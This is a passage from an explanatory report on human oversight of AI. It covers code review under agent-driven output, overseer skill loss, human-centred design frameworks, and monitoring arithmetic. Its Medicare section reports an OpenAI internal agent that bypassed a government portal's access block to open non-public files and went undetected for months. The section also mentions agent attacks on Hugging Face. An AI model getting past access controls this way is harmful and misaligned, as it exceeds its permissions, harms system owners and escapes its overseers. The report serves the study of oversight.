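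The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because they cover a few keen users at well-funded companies describing their own behaviour. Agents can also handle longer tasks now than when the interviews took place.

### Twice the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records instead of interviews to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can comment on before somebody merges it into the main version.

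The company reached its target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of the increase probably had other causes, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, but review changed much more.

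| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end, so these shares don't show how the counts changed. On the same scale, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. People were examining more code, but agents were producing it faster than people could review it.

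The number of reviewers grew by only half, and each handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of skill, as in the earlier example of two reviewers whose caseload rises tenfold. Reviewers also did not give AI-written code less attention. Changes marked as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and after the target was set, they drew about 9% more comments.

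The flat merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because software had taken over part of the decision to approve. The revert rate is better evidence, since a wave of bad code should have forced developers to undo more changes. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, and some faults take years to matter. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit what developers could spend on it.

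Research on other projects gives mixed results, partly because it uses different measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review.

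*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than human ones. More comments can mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code had more problems. The average can also rise while more pull requests get no comments. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

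### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Hiring more reviewers is the obvious remedy for lack of time, though it is expensive. Mitchell and colleagues describe a problem that extra staff might not solve, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's account of plant operators to AI agents. People who leave the work to agents get out of practice, and they become more passive as the agents need less correction.

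*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and contains no new measurements. Its evidence comes from research on other kinds of automation, early studies of AI use, and programmers' accounts of boredom and fatigue. One of the studies of AI use found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. However, writing an essay this way differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person catches.

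The paper also relies on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which aren't fully independent support because Samir Passi is an author of both papers. More importantly, the researchers interviewed each developer only once, so the developers' shortcuts show that oversight was incomplete but not that it had got worse. A developer may have skimmed code from the first day because there was too much to read closely.

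None of the other studies of agents shows a loss of ability either. The typical reviewer at the company in He and colleagues' study commented on as many changes at the end as before, and Claude Code users interrupted more as they gained experience. Both findings are about activity, and a reviewer can stay active while missing more errors. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closer to showing such a loss, but it tested how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they supervised it.

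Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but people can get better at hard tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That could well be true, since experience with one version may mislead a user about the next, but nobody has yet measured it.

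Another objection is that agents will eventually be reliable enough to need no overseer. According to the paper, however, this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and safety rules require oversight now.

The slogan also covers two activities that may have different effects. A developer who reads every line an agent writes may get better at reading code, even as they get worse at writing it. One who hands over the task and skims the result practises neither skill. The evidence gives more reason to worry about the second developer, so the danger may come from delegating work without examining it rather than from oversight itself.

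A randomised trial like the one suggested for colonoscopy could test this, if researchers also planted errors of equal difficulty in the agents' output every month. The argument would have direct support if the share of errors caught fell among users who always had an agent, but not among users who did some of their work without one.

### The Medicare files

The developers in these studies were using agents in their everyday work. By contrast, the agent that opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026 was internal to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* refers to both training and an evaluation, so the agent was still being developed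 or tested, but the website it entered was real.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. When Medicare's statistics portal blocked access to some information, the agent bypassed the restriction. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor. Documents tabled in parliament show how long people took to find out and respond.

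| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |

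Both organisations missed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it only because it later searched old records. That search followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian agency learned of the breach from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. At a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail.

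Review and noticing, two steps in the chain that prevents harm, did eventually happen, but far too late to stop the agent. They still allowed the agency to close the portal. Nearly a month of the delay came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have told the people affected much sooner.

The case also suggests that oversight matters before approval as well as after it. An agent on the open internet can affect other people's systems while its developers are still training or testing it. At that stage there may be no customer watching, and the owners of those systems may not know about the test.

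OpenAI's later search covered billions of training and evaluation runs, too many for people to check by hand. At one minute a run, checking a single billion would take more than 9,000 people working full-time for a year. OpenAI therefore uses its models to look for suspicious activity, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day. The search has led it to notify over 100 organisations of incidents. Staff can follow up on what the models flag, but they would have to check a random sample of the other runs to find out how much the models miss.

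## The case for human-centred AI

Human-centred AI starts with the design, aiming for systems that support people's abilities and keep them in control rather than replacing them. Organisations often build or buy an AI system first and then find somebody to watch it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is one of the best-known advocates of the human-centred approach.

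### Control and automation as separate scales

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the usual way of describing automation as a series of levels, each giving the computer more to do and the person less say. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten such levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The car industry's six levels of self-driving follow the same pattern. Designers who think in these terms expect more automation to reduce human control.

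Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate scales, so both can be high. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it, can tap a different point to focus on, and can edit the result. The table shows the four combinations, with his examples and four possible designs for a device that gives patients pain relief.

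| Human control | Automation | Examples | Pain-relief device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clock, mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low | High | Airbag, pacemaker | A machine chooses the dose from sensors and the time of day |
| High | Low | Bicycle, piano | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents doses too close together |
| High | High | Phone camera, lift | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a model adjusts the dose and prevents an overdose |

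In the last design, the device also explains to patients why it limits the medicine. Staff in a control centre watch hundreds of devices, deal with failures and review the records.

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex tasks that people don't yet understand well. Other tasks call for mainly one or the other. An airbag has to open before anyone could decide, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could act on a reading from a single sensor, and the company neither described it in the manual nor trained pilots to switch it off. Human-centred design can also mean taking a dangerous option away from people. For example, aircraft let pilots engage reverse thrust only when a sensor shows that the plane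 is on the ground.

The two scales have no units, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to be done. Without them, a company can claim that almost any product with an off switch gives people a high level of control. In Shneiderman's everyday examples, the user can see at once that a photograph is blurred or a lift has stopped at the wrong floor. Errors in many AI systems are harder to notice. A radiologist looking at a scan on which the model missed a bleed gets no such signal, and good controls help only if the radiologist notices the error.

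### Support beyond the screen

Shneiderman surrounds the interface with three levels of support:

- **Engineering practice** makes a system reliable. Teams keep audit trails, which are records detailed enough to reconstruct a failure, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. They also test the system against benchmarks and keep reviewing the quality of its data.
- **Safety culture** makes it safe. Leaders commit themselves to safety, staff report problems, and internal boards review failures and near misses.
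- **Independent oversight** makes it trustworthy. Regulators, professional bodies, auditors and insurers examine the system from outside.

Several of the failures in hospitals and cars happened at these levels. Uber's managers made little use of their driver-facing cameras, and Epic overhauled its sepsis model after an outside test. Outside reviewers also have an advantage over a project team because their job doesn't end when an organisation approves the system. But audit trails and review boards need people too, and an organisation can neglect them as easily as a dashboard.

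### Tool or collaborator

Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should remain tools that support human activity. Later writers relax this position. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describes AI as a potential collaborator that can start actions by itself, monitor the user's state and share tasks in both directions. He acknowledges the concern that talk of teamwork could lead designers to build systems that people can't control, and responds that people must keep the leading role and the final decision.

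Giving people final authority over an AI's decisions is a weak safeguard by itself. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had the final say on every recording, and most still failed to report that the AI was getting worse. Thinking of software as a colleague could also lead people to trust it more before it has proved reliable, though Xu is right that a system that starts actions by itself doesn't behave like a camera.

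Xu has also worked with Zaifeng Gao on a framework that covers individual users, organisations and the networks those organisations belong to. This wider scope matters for systems that learn, because the operator who sees a mistake usually can't change the model.

### Intervening without switching the system off

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), Thomas Herrmann of Ruhr University Bochum considers how an operator can intervene in an automated system. He gives the example of a lorry's brake assistant, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends it for a set time, after which it restarts and notifies the driver.

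He calls this an intervention, meaning an exceptional change that ends by itself. It gives operators a middle option between accepting a bad output and shutting down the whole system. It differs from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. In an office, for example, one person can add water for a single cup of coffee without changing the next person's drink.

Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they need. The simplest are pausing the system and rejecting an output. Taking over by hand or correcting one result needs more planning, and temporarily changing the data, a threshold or a rule needs more still. Harder interventions include trying out a change to see what happens, changing how the system will treat future cases, and changing several processes that affect one another. He derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test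 it on users.

An interface for such interventions has to show people enough to decide whether to step in. It must make clear when the intervention starts and ends and who is in control during it, let people undo its effects, and record what they did and why. Shneiderman's principles for interfaces similarly include a continuous display of what the user is working on, feedback on every action, and small, reversible steps. The Therac-25 fell far short of this because it displayed malfunction numbers without explaining them.

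Herrmann says that no complete interface of this kind exists yet, only single features such as the party setting on a heating system. He adds that laboratory tests are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce.

### Keeping the organisation in the loop

An operator who can reject an output may still not dare to. Thomas Herrmann and the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer therefore argue that the organisation has to be in the loop as well. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, sets out eight practices based on their work:

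- Managers decide who may change an output or the model, and give staff time to check.
- Team leaders and personnel departments train staff to reject outputs and encourage them to do so.
- Teams discuss the AI's shortcomings, and colleagues value people who challenge it.
- The organisation tells outsiders, such as a repair service, about changes that affect them.
- Managers watch for changes in technology, markets and the law.
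- Somebody tests new versions and checks whether past overrides were reasonable.
- Staff use repeated overrides as a reason to improve the model.
- The organisation fits the AI into people's existing work, for example by having them form their own view first.

The practices come from research on predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor data to warn that a machine may soon fail. One case was a car manufacturer's chassis division with about 1,500 staff. Early tests produced many false alarms, and an operator had to inspect the machine after each one. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, because they feared that other workers would manipulate it to avoid maintenance tasks. The operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines.

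Both worries are reasonable, and an organisation can partly address both by separating temporary changes from permanent ones. Herrmann describes an arrangement in which operators try out a change and a team that includes supervisors and specialists decides whether to keep it. He notes that managers may see such informal decisions as a loss of control. A written record of each trial and decision would help ease that concern.

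At the second company, a pump manufacturer, data analysts and service technicians investigate together when a model reports unusual readings. If they can explain the readings, they add a rule to the company's ordinary monitoring software, so they can see exactly why a later alarm went off. The analysts also meet the developers every week and can pass on what technicians learn at customers' sites.

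These cases show that companies can organise such work, but not that it catches more errors. The evidence from the car manufacturer comes from four interviews during the system's introduction, and some of the arrangements Herrmann describes were only options under discussion.

### One false alarm, from override to model change

In an invented example, software at a factory detects fluctuating pressure in a pump, predicts that the pump will fail and prepares a repair order for two o'clock. The screen shows the operator the pressure, the threshold and the planned repair. She knows that the night shift flushed the pump and suspects that this explains the reading. She inspects the pump, finds nothing wrong, postpones the order for 24 hours and writes down her reason. The repair team can see that she has put the warning on hold. If the pressure is still fluctuating the next day, the warning returns.

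The audit trail stores the reading, the model version, the override and the reason for it. Two weeks later, a technician adds that the pump has run normally. Engineers should use the technician's finding as the training label, since the operator could have been wrong.

At the next quarterly review, the team finds that the software issued 60 warnings, of which 15 were real and 45 false. Thirty of the false ones came within two hours of flushing. One override needed no change to the model, but thirty of the same kind do. The analysts test two changes on the 60 recorded warnings:

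| Change | False warnings removed | Real warnings lost | Share of remaining warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Raise the threshold for all pumps | 36 | 3 | 57% |
| Ignore fluctuations for two hours after flushing | 30 | 0 | 50% |

The higher threshold gives the better-looking percentage, but it would miss three failing pumps, so the team prefers the narrower change. That change lost none of the 15 real warnings, but this is weak evidence, since the true loss could still be as high as 18%. The team therefore runs the new version in the background for a few months and compares its warnings with what happens to the pumps. Somebody who did not write the change then approves it, the engineers keep the old version in case they need it, and the operators learn what has changed.

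The process began because one operator doubted a warning. If she had accepted it, the factory would have replaced a healthy pump and recorded a successful repair. Because accepted errors can look like successes in the log, a technician should also examine some of the pumps that the factory replaces. The override log also omits failures that came without a warning, which the factory discovers only when a pump breaks down.

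### A framework for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work among three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, people watch and correct individual outputs. In systemic oversight, others look for patterns across many cases and change the model or the way staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy, and responds partly to the EU AI Act.

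The main example is software for detecting bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong output and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer sees similar errors accumulating and considers the effect on patients. A committee can then limit the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the supplier. One person may hold several of these roles, but somebody must hold each one.

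Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a reviewer is not enough. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for people overseeing AI: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together with the AI than either would alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects, because a person who can take over safely during a power cut may still be poor at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

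For monitoring to work, the relevant information has to exist, and people have to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to work, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is practical at that moment. The paper turns these conditions into a template that organisations can fill in. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Organisations can use the template to find gaps like this before anyone is harmed, but the researchers didn't measure whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

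### Friction, rotation and practice

Some remedies aim to keep the reviewer alert. One is deliberate friction, which makes approval slower or harder. Herrmann recommends having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, so that they reflect on it and possibly reject it. Answering first didn't help in the heart-sound experiment, however.

Independent answers could still be useful to a safety officer, who could compare many doctors' first answers with the AI's and notice a drop in agreement even if none of the doctors did. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 75% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their first answers will agree with it in 70% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 50%, agreement falls to 50%, and if it is always wrong, agreement falls to 25%. The drop wouldn't show whether the doctors or the AI had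 got worse, but it would give the officer a reason to find out.

Adding friction to a review takes time. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day at 90 seconds each works for five hours. Another minute per case raises that to 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than a seven-hour shift. Adding the minute to a random fifth of the cases takes only 40 minutes a day and still provides 40 independent answers. If an organisation adds friction to every case without adding staff, people may hurry through the extra step.

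Staff rotation, one of Johann Laux's proposals, could stop reviewers from approving decisions out of habit. New reviewers also have no loyalty to past decisions. But they don't know which errors the system tends to make, so an organisation should rotate staff gradually and have departing reviewers pass on what they have learned.

Overseers need practice because their skills can fade, the problem that led Bainbridge to recommend regular periods of manual control. Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude that organisations must deliberately invest in maintaining their overseers' expertise. Managers could set aside some cases for staff to handle without AI and compare their accuracy with earlier results. This would take up some of the time the AI was meant to save, and a hospital would also have to make sure that patients treated without AI didn't get worse care.

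### What experiments have found

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues, 2026; first published online in 2025) reports a field experiment with sales experts at a multinational pharmaceutical company. One group worked as usual, while two others received the same AI tool. For one of these two groups, the researchers adapted work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each person's way of thinking. They classified people as "adaptors", who tend to prefer improving things within existing rules, or "innovators", who tend to prefer new approaches.

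| Group | Meetings with doctors and other decision-makers | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI with adapted working arrangements | 40% more | 16% more |
| AI without them | 20% fewer | 20% lower |

The figures come from a Stockholm School of Economics press release, *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. If both sales figures use the group without AI as their baseline, people with adapted arrangements sold about 45% more than people who had the same tool without the adaptations.

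Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the unadapted version left people with conflicting or unclear roles. Login frequency also indicated that adaptation changed how people used the tool, which explained part of the effect. The researchers changed all four arrangements together, so the headline results can't show which one mattered most.

This is good evidence that the way work is organised around an AI tool can turn a gain into a loss. It is much weaker evidence about oversight, because a salesperson finds out whether a meeting took place, while a reviewer may never learn about a missed error. The experiment also measured sales, which can rise without people getting better at noticing bad advice.

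Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied oversight more directly. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI system had graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as learning where the AI tended to make mistakes and concentrating on borderline grades.

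The participants then designed interfaces on paper. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues used these wishes and research on job design to develop twelve recommendations. The workshops show what reviewers find helpful but didn't test whether the new interfaces would help them catch more errors. Preferences can also mislead, since some participants liked to concentrate on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, and a model's worst mistakes may be in other tests.

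A fair trial would show two groups of reviewers the same outputs with the same planted errors, but give one group an ordinary interface and the other a human-centred one. It would run for months, keep the errors rare, and count both the errors reviewers caught and the correct outputs they wrongly changed.

### Does the design still need a watchful person?

Critics can object that human-centred AI repeats the assumption it is meant to correct. People still have to doubt the output before they use the intervention button, and read the log before engineers change the model. Herrmann partly answers this by saying that users shouldn't have to monitor everything or intervene routinely. But if they intervene only in exceptional cases, they face the same problem as anyone looking for rare errors.

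The chain of probabilities from the first section shows the limits of better controls. In that example, people stopped about 45% of harmful errors. If a perfect interface ensured that they always acted in time on the errors they noticed, the share would rise to 63%. But if they noticed only 30% of the errors they reviewed, instead of 70%, they would stop just 27% even with that interface. Designers therefore also have to help people notice errors, through better information, planted errors or independent samples.

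Shneiderman acknowledges that questions remain, including the loss of skills that people need when automation fails and the difficulty of staying vigilant when they rarely have to act. Gaube and colleagues still name both as challenges six years later. The approach is more convincing as a way to help skilled, vigilant people intervene than as a way to maintain their skills and vigilance.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

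A further objection is that adding a person can lower accuracy. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results looked more promising for tasks in which people created something, such as a text. Combining the two tended to improve performance when the person alone was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better.

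Simple arithmetic helps explain this for yes-or-no decisions. With e, h and f as in the override-rate formula (the shares of outputs that are wrong, of wrong ones corrected and of correct ones spoiled), the error rate after review is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

so review helps only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils 3% of the correct ones. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, review lowers the error rate to 12.4%. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer raises it to about 3.9%. To lower the error rate in the second case, the reviewer would have to spoil less than about 1% of the correct outputs.

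The average over many experiments doesn't settle what a particular organisation should do. Reviewers at work may have information that the AI lacks, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did. Some errors also matter more than others, so a hospital might accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. And people may want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having somebody who can explain and answer for it.

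*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank, in which some customers received investment advice from an AI alone and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The results went against the concern that bankers would override the AI inefficiently. But investment advice differs from diagnosis, and a study of one bank can't establish how reviewers behave elsewhere.

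An organisation can test whether human review helps by measuring the error rates of the AI alone, the person alone and the two together on the same random sample. If the AI alone does best, managers could ask people to look for unusual cases and patterns of failure instead of deciding every case. The comparison needs repeating because drift can make the AI worse and the reviewer useful again.

### Alternatives to human review

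Automated monitoring can examine every action without tiring, but it has the same difficulty with rare errors. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful actions, miss the other ten, and flag 9,999 harmless ones. If people spent one minute on each flag, the organisation would need about 24 full-time reviewers, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be real. Letting the monitor block actions by itself would save this work, but it would also stop about 10,000 harmless actions every day.

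Fixed limits can prevent harm even when nobody is paying attention. The lock on a pain-relief device keeps the total dose below a maximum, whatever a patient asks for or a model has learned. Gaube and colleagues suggest that systems made up of several models or agents may need such limits before release, because people may be unable to oversee them in real time. Limits work only for harms that designers can foresee and define. A maximum dose does not protect a patient who gets too little pain relief.

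Designers can also limit how a model adapts by locking it between updates or requiring an expert to approve every change from retraining. This gives engineers time to test each version and prevents one operator's mistake from altering the model overnight. However, a locked model may go out of date. Herrmann describes a broader choice for organisations between using only highly reliable systems and using less reliable ones under strict human oversight. Less reliable systems may leave people more interesting work, but organisations may not be able to keep up the oversight these systems need.

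If none of these measures is good enough, an organisation can choose not to use the system, or withdraw it. Google withdrew Flu Trends, which used people's searches to predict outbreaks. Shneiderman recounts that it worked at first but that its programmers had not anticipated changes in search software and users' behaviour. Scholars also question whether adding oversight could make some systems ethically acceptable, such as weapons that kill without a human decision.

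Not deploying an AI system can also do harm, because people make mistakes without AI. If staff alone get 10 cases in 1,000 seriously wrong and a supervised system gets 6 wrong, not using the system harms four more people per 1,000. If drift later doubles the system's errors to 12, keeping it becomes the worse choice. The organisation can make that comparison only if it keeps measuring the error rate and still has staff who can do the work without the system.
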